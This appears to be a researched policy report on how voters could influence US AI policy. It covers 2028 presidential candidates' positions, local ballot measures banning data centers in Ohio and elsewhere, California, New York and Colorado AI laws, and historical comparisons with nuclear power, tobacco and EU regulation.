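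Trump's possible successors have more reason than he does to worry about voters, but they also need his support. Vice President JD Vance told students in Alabama on December 1 that voters had punished Republicans who seemed "indifferent to their struggles". He warned that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves" but did not break directly with Trump, who still has great influence over the party's nomination (Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026)). DeSantis, who doesn't serve in the administration, has been freer to disagree. For now, Trump probably restrains Vance more than the reverse. This could change as the primaries approach, especially if Trump's support stops being an advantage.

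Donors can no longer pay for a Trump re-election campaign, but they can finance his party and the next nominee. Reuters' *L'audition de Jensen Huang donne un premier aperçu d'un enjeu pour 2028* reports that wealthy Silicon Valley investors helped launch Vance's political career, and that Vance played a leading part in Huang's return to Nvidia. Some of these donors want the opposite of what most voters want on AI rules.

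Congress has the most direct means of restraining Trump. From January, Senate Democrats can refuse to confirm his nominees, and both chambers can use spending bills to stop agencies from carrying out an order, though Trump can veto those bills. The House could impeach Trump by a simple majority, but removal would take 67 senators. None of these powers can force a president to enforce a safety policy vigorously.

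### Would Trump sign a strong AI law?

The best argument that Trump might sign is the accord's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six companies have accepted outside audits in principle, so a law requiring audits would be less of a defeat for the industry than a year ago. Trump has also been asking Congress for a national standard since March 2026. A bill that replaced weaker state laws would give him part of that, and signing it would make it harder for Democrats to run against his party on AI in 2028.

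Vance's speech offers a little more support. He said voters "don't just want executive orders or tax cuts" and called on both parties to legislate. But the law he asked for would protect free speech from AI, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He also said superintelligence would be "just fine" as long as people controlled it.

Reuters reports that Trump has opposed any meaningful federal oversight and has shown little willingness to change course, even after some industry leaders asked for stricter rules. He wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He can cite the accord as proof that no law is necessary, and signing a Democratic bill would let his opponents share the victory.

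Trump is therefore much more likely to sign a bill that writes the accord's audits into law, perhaps in return for limits on state laws, than one that lets the government block a model's release. A serious AI incident could change his mind about blocking releases. He could also accept that power if it were part of a defense bill he didn't want to veto.

### The 2028 calendar

The Democratic Party plans 12 debates for the 2028 presidential race, five of them in 2027. The first is planned for June 2027, well before anyone votes (CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race*). No Democrat had formally declared by late November 2026.

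South Carolina will hold the first Democratic primary on January 22, 2028, followed by Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia, according to KUNM's *New Mexico's Hispanic voters get nod via primary date change* (2026). New Mexico's date is February 15, but its legislature still has to pass a law allowing it. New Hampshire may not follow this order, because its law requires it to vote first. The Republican Party sets its own rules and may use different dates.

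Campaigns will begin competing over AI within months of the new Congress taking office. Advocates who wait for the general election will miss the chance to influence whom each party nominates.

### Where the likely candidates stand

Democratic positions have moved quickly. In August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates about Bernie Sanders's call to stop building AI that humans can't control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, 2026). None embraced it, and about half didn't respond. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and several of the same politicians responded within a day. By September 23, two of them, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, were co-sponsoring a Sanders bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until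 a federal regulator is operating.

The politicians' positions below are as of early December 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) covers many of the Democrats, and Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of Vance.

| Possible candidate | Position on AI |
|---|---|
| JD Vance (R), vice president | Fears that regulation would help China and the largest companies, but warns of inequality and "wage slaves" |
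| Marco Rubio (R), secretary of state | Has said little about AI; long record of hostility to China's government |
| Ron DeSantis (R), Florida governor | Stronger consumer protection and limits on data centers |
| Gavin Newsom (D), California governor | Federal rules at least as strict as California's; is exploring a required "kill switch" |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D), House member | Pause on advanced AI and on data centers until Congress adopts safeguards |
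| Ro Khanna (D), House member | Federal agency to certify models, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified ones |
| Pete Buttigieg (D), former transportation secretary | Regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation, including a "kill switch" |
| Josh Shapiro (D), Pennsylvania governor | Federal standards, and possibly a slowdown until advanced systems are safe |
| Mark Kelly (D), senator | Tax on leading AI companies to pay for training and unemployment benefits |
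| Ruben Gallego (D), senator | Public jobs for displaced workers, paid for by taxes on the technology industry |
| Wes Moore (D), Maryland governor | Protection for workers and people's likenesses; humans must stay in control |

Rubio's entry is based on a commenter's summary under Herd's post, so it may leave out recent statements. He matters because he now polls about level with Vance among Republicans.

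Many of these plans need Congress to pass new laws. Kelly's and Gallego's depend on new taxes, while Khanna's would require a new agency and new criminal offenses. A president could begin Shapiro's slowdown without Congress by negotiating with companies or other governments, but could not easily impose it on every developer. Primary voters who choose a candidate for such promises will therefore still depend on the Senate.

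Candidates who agree on regulation disagree about the danger. Buttigieg has said that AI "of course" threatens humanity. Ocasio-Cortez takes safety concerns seriously but calls "tech oligarchs themselves" the biggest threat. Those views could lead them to decide differently on, for example, a safety agreement that left the largest companies in control.

Newsom has the longest record on AI for voters to judge. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed a milder frontier safety law in 2025 and sped up two more laws by executive order in September 2026. He has since offered to call a special legislative session on AI. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, notes that California's budget relies on tax revenue from the AI boom and that the state's budget analyst has warned of severe shortfalls if the boom ends. A president who promised to slow AI would face the same conflict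 nationally.

### The argument for concentrating on the primaries

Herd thinks people who worry about AI catastrophe should try to elect a president of either party who shares their concern. The public already dislikes AI. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found about three people concerned about AI for every one excited, with little difference between the parties. Herd expects layoffs and accidents to increase that dislike, so that nearly every nominee will sound cautious in the general election. Voters can choose between sincerely and insincerely cautious candidates only in the primaries, so Herd wants advocates to spend the time until the end of 2027 persuading plausible candidates. Herd adds that forecasts place much of the probability of human-level AI's arrival in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

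One critic replies that AI is far too minor an issue to decide many primary votes. In the poll the critic cites, a third of voters named the economy as their main concern and 7% named immigration, while AI didn't register. About half saw no difference between the parties on AI or didn't care. Herd concedes that the post should have said its argument depends on AI becoming more prominent. But concerns other than the economy are so scattered that AI wouldn't have to grow much as an issue to match immigration's 7%, and Herd thinks that would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire.

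Another critic fears that a candidate who talks about AI safety will use it to attack the other party and make a shared concern partisan. Herd answers that primary candidates mostly attack rivals in their own party, and suggests that advocates concentrate on conservatives to keep the issue balanced. Keeping it balanced may already be difficult because, according to Walters, Democrats spent more than $100 million on midterm ads that accused Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies.

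Some commenters would rather act now, for instance by opposing data centers or making developers liable for harm. Herd is unsure about liability because it might prevent the small disasters that would persuade the public to accept a slowdown. A commenter aptly compares this to refusing to wear a seatbelt so that minor crashes will teach you to drive carefully. Advocates could also pursue a law in 2027 while working on the primaries.

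The weakest step in Herd's argument is the claim that a concerned president "could easily slow development". A general slowdown would need either the industry's cooperation or legal powers that courts might reject. If Herd is right about how much a president can do alone, the plan is also risky, because a president who wanted to speed AI up or use it against opponents would have the same powers. Herd accepts that concern and considers it another reason to elect someone trustworthy.

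A candidate's sincerity is also hard to judge. Herd argues that politicians with no firm opinion tend to come to believe what they say in public, particularly if they hire advisers who believe it. Voters would have better evidence from decisions that went against a candidate's own interests, such as signing a bill that donors opposed.

### Why few voters decide a primary

Early primary voters have a lot of influence because donors, reporters and other voters quickly abandon candidates who do badly, so people in later states choose from a shorter list. In the 2020 Democratic primary in South Carolina, Biden won with about 262,000 of about 540,000 votes, in a year when about 158 million people voted in the general election. Two of his main rivals dropped out and endorsed him within two days, and he then won 10 of the 14 states that voted on Super Tuesday.

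Small groups matter even more when many candidates are running. A Democratic candidate generally needs 15% of a state's vote to win any of its statewide delegates. If turnout matched 2020, a candidate with 13% in South Carolina would need about 10,800 more votes to reach that threshold. An organization that could persuade that many people to base their vote on AI would matter to several campaigns, even if AI remained a minor issue nationally. So would opponents of regulation, or a union that wants new data centers for the construction jobs.

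Money buys less influence in a presidential primary than in a House race. Think Big spent about $89 per voter against Alex Bores. To match that rate in South Carolina alone, a group would need about $48 million, close to what the whole Leading the Future network is known to have spent in 2026. Presidential candidates also get far more news coverage, so voters rely less on ads to learn who they are.

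Both sides are already preparing for the 2028 election. In *2028*, published the day after the midterms, OpenAI's global affairs chief called AI the "number-one issue" of the next presidential election and set out five questions for candidates to answer (Lehane, 2026). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who favored more regulation, has begun a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

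The Democratic Party is trying to limit outside money. HuffPost's *2028 Dem Presidential Candidates Must Disavow Super PACs To Make Debate Stage* reports that, to debate, candidates must sign a pledge disavowing any super PAC or nonprofit that supports them or attacks their opponents. The pledge covers groups that want stricter AI rules and groups that want looser ones. It doesn't apply to the general election and can't stop anyone from spending. An industry group could still run ads attacking a candidate who favored strict rules, and the candidate's rivals would benefit from the ads even though they would have to denounce them.

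## State laws and local ballot measures

Voters can change AI policy in their own town before 2028. In June 2026 a developer proposed a data center in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a city of about 6,600 people. Five months later, on November 3, voters there banned large data centers. The FRONTIER Act's safety plans would become binding 17 months after that election at the earliest.

Local votes avoid most of the veto points that slow Congress, but they apply only to land and buildings. Rules for AI models have come from state legislatures, where voters have less direct control and companies have had more time to bargain.

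### How Upper Sandusky got its vote

Smartland Energy wanted to build data centers and a gas power plant on about 146 acres near the northern edge of Upper Sandusky, a project worth roughly $900 million. Residents objected at public meetings, and the company withdrew its zoning request. On July 6 the city council approved a six-month moratorium, according to *A town of 6,600 people took on a $900 million AI data center* in Tom's Guide. A council can end its own moratorium early, so residents also set out to amend the city charter, which only voters can change.

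Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide group, helped draft a ban on data centers with peak demand above 25 megawatts. In Ohio, a petition for such a ban generally needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last city election. In the city of Heath, where 2,199 people had voted, that meant 220 signatures, according to The Reporting Project, a local news site.

Organizers in Upper Sandusky at first believed they needed 155 signatures to put their ban on the ballot. They submitted 301 on August 3, but election officials accepted only 192, and the requirement turned out to be 212, leaving them 20 short with hours left before the deadline. On August 5 they submitted 50 more, of which officials accepted 37, bringing the total to 229, 17 more than required. The ban passed in November by 1,893 votes to 568.

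Smartland said it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect (Evans 2026, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*). But the ban applies only within the city limits, and some of the surrounding townships have no comparable zoning rules, so a developer could try again a few miles away.

Local officials can also block petitions. In Trenton, Ohio, the council rejected a petition to ban data centers that had 336 valid signatures. It interpreted "10% of the electors" as 10% of registered voters, which meant 820 signatures were required. Counting only people who had voted in the last election would have lowered the requirement to 128, according to WVXU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to hold the vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election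 Ballot* (2026), and the ban passed with 80% of the vote.

The same court kept an initiative in Wilmington off the ballot because one clause would have let people sue data centers for zoning violations (WYSO's *Wilmington data center ordinance can’t be added to November ballot* (2026)). Organizers had gathered more than enough signatures in a week and a half, but they will have to start again. Small groups can meet the signature requirement fairly easily, but they may need a good lawyer, and the one who helped the Upper Sandusky group worked for free.

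### The November 2026 measures

As of November 9, voters had sided against data centers in 44 of 47 local contests and with the industry in one. Officials were still counting votes in the other two. Evans took these figures from the website Data Centers on the Ballot.

Other totals differ mainly because trackers count different things. Ballotpedia's tally of 41 covers local measures on restricting construction that were on the November 3 ballot, while *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) gives a figure of at least 50 for all of 2026. Another tracker found 46 measures, 33 to limit data centers and 13 to permit them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Early totals were also incomplete because five places had not posted any results by the morning after the election.

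These were local decisions in ten states, and no state banned data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures in 18 communities, since Wilmington voted separately on four parcels of land. Of the 21 listed in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 11 ban either all data centers or large ones, and these passed with between 61% and 82% of the vote. Under milder measures, Grove City will hold a citywide vote on each very large project, and the village of Perry will make developers who want tax breaks post a bond to back up their promises. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)).

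The Cato Institute objects that the industry's near-total defeat hides this variety and that Ohio accounts for much of the defeat. Communities also usually voted because someone had proposed a project nearby and opponents had organized, so the results are weak evidence about places without a proposal. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults in the state opposed data centers in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Each of the 11 bans received a larger majority.

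Money did not help the industry much. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, but the result would be notable even if the advantage were much smaller, because Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning changes more minds on ballot measures than in general elections. One explanation is that voters already knew about the subject. An Upper Sandusky organizer told Evans that people didn't need to be educated about data centers and only needed a chance to sign.

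The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where three-quarters of voters rejected a proposal to add a review step for large industrial projects. A data center was already under construction there. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports that a council member feared the measure would lead the developer to take the site, and its tax revenue, out of the town. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. The organizer who proposed it said "even I would've voted no", given how the town had worded the question.

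### Recalls in Piqua

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three of the officials who had approved a data center. In 2025 the city commission backed a $1 billion project for Meta on city-owned land. It used an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). On November 3, 2026, at least 70% of voters chose to recall each of the three commissioners, who included the mayor and vice mayor. Two of the replacements ran unopposed (WVXU, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*, 2026). Voters in nearby Urbana recalled their mayor the same day.

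A recall largely avoids issue bundling. Piqua's voters could punish the commissioners for one decision without choosing between parties or waiting for the end of a term, but they did so a year after the approval, when the project was already under way. Voters also banned data centers above 25 megawatts, though the city says it is unclear whether the ban affects Meta's data center. They will vote on a related charter amendment on February 2, 2027 (WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026)).

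The recalls may matter more as a warning to officials elsewhere, though many of those officials are less exposed to recall than Piqua's. In Union, Ohio, residents want to recall three council members who approved a data center. The city's charter requires a recall to coincide with a regular municipal election, and the next such election is in November 2027, when the three are up for re-election anyway, according to WHIO-TV's *Citizens working to recall city officials over Montgomery County data center* (2026).

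### A statewide ban in Ohio

Conserve Ohio wants to put the 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution, which would also cover townships, where city bans don't apply. The attorney general approved its petition for circulation in March 2026. The group then had until July 1 to gather about 413,000 valid signatures, including a minimum number from each of 44 of the state's 88 counties. After six weeks it had about 27,000, according to VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026).

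By mid-November the group had about 150,000 signatures, according to an organizer, and it is now aiming for the 2027 ballot. But it needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor. Turnout in 2026 was the highest since 1990, so the new threshold will probably be above 459,000 (WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026)). If the deadline is again July 1, volunteers will have to collect signatures about twice as fast as they have so far, even if every signature is valid. Most successful campaigns pay professionals to collect them, which typically costs $2 million to $3 million.

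The amendment probably would not apply to data centers already operating or under construction, so the longer it is delayed, the more of them would be exempt. The campaign also continues city by city. In Columbus, the state capital, organizers need just over 12,000 signatures to put a ban to a vote in 2027 (Shillcock 2026, *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027*).

### What the new governors can do

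A governor can tell state agencies to stop issuing permits, appoint some of the regulators who decide how data centers connect to the grid, and veto bills. Repealing a tax break or passing permanent rules requires the legislature. Governors can also block restrictions, as Maine's governor did in 2026 by vetoing a statewide moratorium on data centers that the legislature had passed.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa will have to order a new permit pause when she takes office on January 19, 2027, because Greg Abbott has ended his. That gives developers more than two months' notice. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) points out that some developers now have a reason to apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before a pause begins.

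Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has said she will immediately sign an executive order to pause data center construction, but she concedes that she first has to find out what existing agreements with developers allow (CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia Power, the state's main utility, supplies data centers, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. This will give her an ally that Hinojosa lacks, and the commission can make a data center more expensive long after a pause ends.

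Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, backs only a "conditional" moratorium, which would last until developers agreed to terms such as paying all their utility costs. Republicans still control the state legislature. A Conserve Ohio organizer dismissed her promise as "political doublespeak".

### How much computing capacity is at stake

Estimates of the votes' effect on planned capacity range from a few percent to nearly half. The high estimates include projects that a pause could affect, while the low ones include only those it would actually delay.

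| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Planned expansion that state and local moratoria could affect | 45%, including about 25% in Texas |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in states whose governor has promised or imposed a pause | 41% |
| Rystad Energy | Expected capacity that still needs approval | 16% |
| Rystad Energy | Delay from a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | about 3 GW of 121 GW expected in 2027–2030 |
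| SemiAnalysis | Delay from local moratoria and New York's pause | 2.3 GW, against 38 GW due in 2027 |

Goldman's 45% comes from Exame's *Por que o Texas virou epicentro do temor que derrubou as bolsas* (2026). A month earlier, the bank had said that political opposition would have little effect through 2027, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. The two statements are compatible because much of the capacity due by then already has its permits. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimated in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was under construction, but most of the capacity they expected for 2028 was not.

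The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published that estimate, also checked more than 300 local moratoria against project records and found only three projects likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) explains why. Moratoria don't cancel existing approvals, and short ones can expire before a project needs its next permit. Others don't cover the land where a project is planned. Brownsville, Texas, has a moratorium, but it doesn't apply to the data center SpaceX plans there because the city removed the site from its limits.

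The audit leaves out the state permit pause in Texas, and it can't count projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks all kinds of local opposition, found a much larger effect, estimating that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). But a developer that loses one site can look for another, so this figure overstates how much computing capacity the country lost.

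Rystad estimates that even a long pause in Texas would have a modest effect. If pauses continued for a year beyond September 2027, the country would have about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less. Rystad expects rules on grid connections to have a longer-lasting effect. From January, new contracts in Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. A 1,000-megawatt project could have to put up $1.5 billion, which would discourage speculative developers more than a pause they can wait out.

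Whether a new ban stops a project that has already begun depends partly on the courts. Trenton's ban blocks the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center (WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026)), but the developer Prologis says it doesn't affect the 250-megawatt project it is already building there. A lawyer for Conserve Ohio disagrees, because Prologis has done only site work. Ohio courts have not settled when a project of this size gains the right to continue under the old rules, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. The city of Urbana could owe more than $100 million if it loses a lawsuit that the developer Thor Equities brought over earlier restrictions. Thor has offered to settle by paying the city $50 million if it can build.

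Cato thinks communities should be free to refuse data centers but worries that smaller American firms will run short of computing capacity. It cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign that investment may go elsewhere, although Google, as a global company, might have made that investment anyway. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the Indiana radio station WOWO that communities that refuse data centers could miss out on economic opportunities. Trenton's voters knew they were giving up money, because the city had said data centers would pay for a year without its general fund property tax and bring in millions of dollars for schools.

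Supporters can reply that limiting construction gives communities bargaining power. The day after the election, a data center industry group promised to operate transparently and not to strain local power and water supplies. OpenAI then offered to pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure. These promises are voluntary, but they address voters' complaints.

Local ballot measures on data centers don't address how companies build or test AI. A developer could meet every local demand about noise, water and electricity bills and then train a dangerous model in the data center. At most, frontier AI might arrive slightly later if enough places banned data centers.

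### Three state AI laws

California, New York and Colorado have each tried to regulate AI systems directly. All three laws became weaker before they applied to anyone.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Colorado's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 | May 17, 2024; replacement May 14, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (replacement) |
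| Covers | Developers of frontier AI | Developers of frontier AI | AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Tell people when AI has influenced a decision; let them correct data and ask for human review |
| Removed along the way | Outside audits from 2030 | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Duty to prevent discrimination; impact assessments |

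SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law. After vetoing the first, SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about safety. Wiener wrote that recommendation into SB 53 in July. In September, legislators removed the bill's audit requirement and limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

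The law requires those developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. But each company writes its own plan and can make it easier to comply with by keeping it vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was about the company's wording because California had set no safety standard of its own.

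SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local voters can't require safety tests for frontier models. They can still vote to keep a data center out of their town.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. The governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Companies that lose in the legislature therefore get several more months to lobby one person, after most of the public debate is over. Hochul used this power to replace much of the act with language close to California's SB 53 and to cut its fines. The final version is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an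 office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Colorado acted first and has taken the longest to put its law into effect. The original law required companies to assess the effects of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. They passed a replacement 47 days before that deadline. If the replacement takes effect on schedule, it will do so nearly 32 months after Polis signed the original law, whereas SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed.

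Voters had little to do with most of these changes. Neither California nor New York held a general election for governor or the legislature between the introduction and signing of its bill (SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York). In Colorado, Polis remained governor and Democrats kept control of the legislature after the 2024 election. Bargaining between companies, governors and legislators explains the revisions better than elections do.

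### How the laws could be undone

Congress could override all three laws, wholly or in part, as the original FRONTIER Act would do to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Cato supports national rules because it argues that a California or New York law can become "de facto federal regulation", made by legislators whom most Americans can't vote out. That complaint about accountability is fair, but a federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would give voters in every state less control, including voters in the states that had passed laws.

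Companies and the Justice Department can also challenge state AI laws in court, and Trump's December 2025 order directs the department to do so. One argument is that states may not regulate business beyond their borders. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the affected farms are in other states.

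A free speech challenge to California's SB 53 may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. An AI company could make a similar objection to publishing a safety plan. California could answer that such a plan mostly describes what the company does, which makes it closer to an ordinary safety disclosure. No court has settled how far that answer would protect SB 53.

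A lawsuit can help weaken a law even if nobody wins it. xAI argued that Colorado's original law violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the law for a year before either went to court, so they might have replaced it anyway. But the case gave them another reason to agree on a replacement quickly. Once they did, the companies no longer had to persuade a judge that the original law was unconstitutional.

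## How long elections took to change technology policy in other cases

In 1978 Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear power plant in a single day. In 1998 German voters elected a government that wanted to end nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. The table compares these cases with US tobacco regulation and with three attempts to regulate AI outside the United States. Its last column gives the policy lag, which is the time from the vote to the first binding rule, though the full effect often came much later.

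| Case | Public demand | Vote | Law | Effect | Reversal or delay | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, nuclear power | Mass protests, 1977 | Referendum, November 5, 1978 | Ban, December 15, 1978 | Plant never started | None | None |
| Germany, nuclear power | Protests from the early 1970s | September 27, 1998 | In force April 2002 | First closure November 2003, last April 2023 | Extension in 2010, cancelled in 2011 | 43 months |
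| United States, tobacco | After the Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | November 4, 2008 | June 22, 2009 | Ban on flavored cigarettes, September 2009 | Court rejected an earlier attempt, 2000 | 11 months |
| European Union, AI | No clear date | May 2019 | In force August 1, 2024 | First bans February 2025, full effect due August 2028 | Some rules postponed, 2026 | 68 months |
| Canada, AI | No clear date | September 2021 | None | None | Bill lapsed, January 2025 | 62 months so far |
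| United Kingdom, AI | No clear date | July 4, 2024 | None | None | Promise unfulfilled | 29 months so far |

Only Austria voted on the policy itself. The other starting dates are debatable, especially the European one, because AI was hardly an issue in the 2019 campaign.

### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Austria's parliament had unanimously backed a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and construction began in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to inform citizens about the benefits of nuclear power, but the campaign set off a public debate, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Parliament then passed a law allowing the plant to start, subject to a binding referendum. Voters rejected the law by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Forty days later, parliament banned nuclear power.

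Even this vote wasn't entirely about nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the plant. He stayed on and won the next election with a larger majority.

The referendum took effect at once because nobody had to negotiate a schedule or write detailed rules. The plant had never supplied electricity, so no one had to replace its output, and publicly owned utilities had built it, so there was no private owner to compensate. Taxpayers and electricity customers bore the loss, about €1.4 billion in today's money.

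In 1998, Germany's 19 working reactors produced about 30% of its electricity and belonged largely to private companies. The Green Party wanted to close them quickly, but its larger coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wanted to avoid power shortages and compensation claims. The coalition bargained with the utilities until June 2000, when the utilities accepted a phase-out in return for permission to run each reactor for about 32 years from when it began operating. The resulting law took effect in April 2002.

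Most of the 25 years Germany took to close its reactors were built into the deal. The newest reactors had started in the late 1980s, so 32 years of operation would have kept them running until about 2021. The later reversals were dramatic but moved the final date by only a year or two.

A center-right government elected in Germany in 2009 extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, effective December 2010. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down for three months, and on June 30 parliament voted to close all reactors by the end of 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine later led the government to keep the last three running until April 15, 2023.

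Germany held no federal election between extending the lives of its nuclear reactors and cancelling that extension after the Fukushima accident. But two weeks after the accident, Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for more than half a century, to a Green-led coalition. Merkel may have changed course partly to avoid further losses, although she said the accident had changed her view of the risks. The accident made an existing worry much more salient in a country where most people already disliked nuclear power, even though German reactors were no more dangerous than before. Politicians could also return to a phase-out that parliament had designed a decade earlier. After years of lawsuits over the hasty reversal, the government agreed in 2021 to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion.

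### Tobacco in the United States

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesperson, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission soon planned to require strong warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Tobacco companies lobbied Congress, which in 1965 passed a law requiring a milder warning on packs. The law barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other warning on packs, and blocked mandatory warnings in advertisements for several years. Opponents of preemption fear that AI companies will likewise use a weak federal law to prevent stronger rules.

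Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971 but gave no agency broad authority over cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that authority in 1996, and tobacco companies sued. In 1998, a bill to give the FDA the authority failed in the Senate after an industry advertising campaign that cost about $40 million. Supporters had 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had never given the FDA this authority.

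The last stage was quick. In July 2008 the House passed a new bill by 326 votes to 102, but President George W. Bush's administration opposed it. Barack Obama won the presidency that November and signed a similar bill less than eight months later. The industry had also split. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

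Federal authority over tobacco took 11 months or 45 years, depending on the starting point. The longer figure better reflects the industry's power to delay a law, but it overstates how long the country went without any policy on smoking. Taxes, local smoking bans and lawsuits had already made smoking more expensive or less convenient, and the share of adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to 21% in 2009. The companies kept fighting individual rules after the 2009 law passed. The law called for graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but lawsuits were still keeping them off 15 years later.

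### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on them. In July 2019, shortly after that year's European elections, the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, more than a year late.

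The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Parliament and the Council later added a chapter of rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). These rules matter most for frontier AI, and a faster process might have left them out.

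Parliament approved the act in March 2024, less than three months before the next European elections. The election gave the negotiators a useful deadline, because a new Parliament could have reopened their compromise. But the election gave voters no say over the law before its adoption, and the rules were due to take effect in stages after it.

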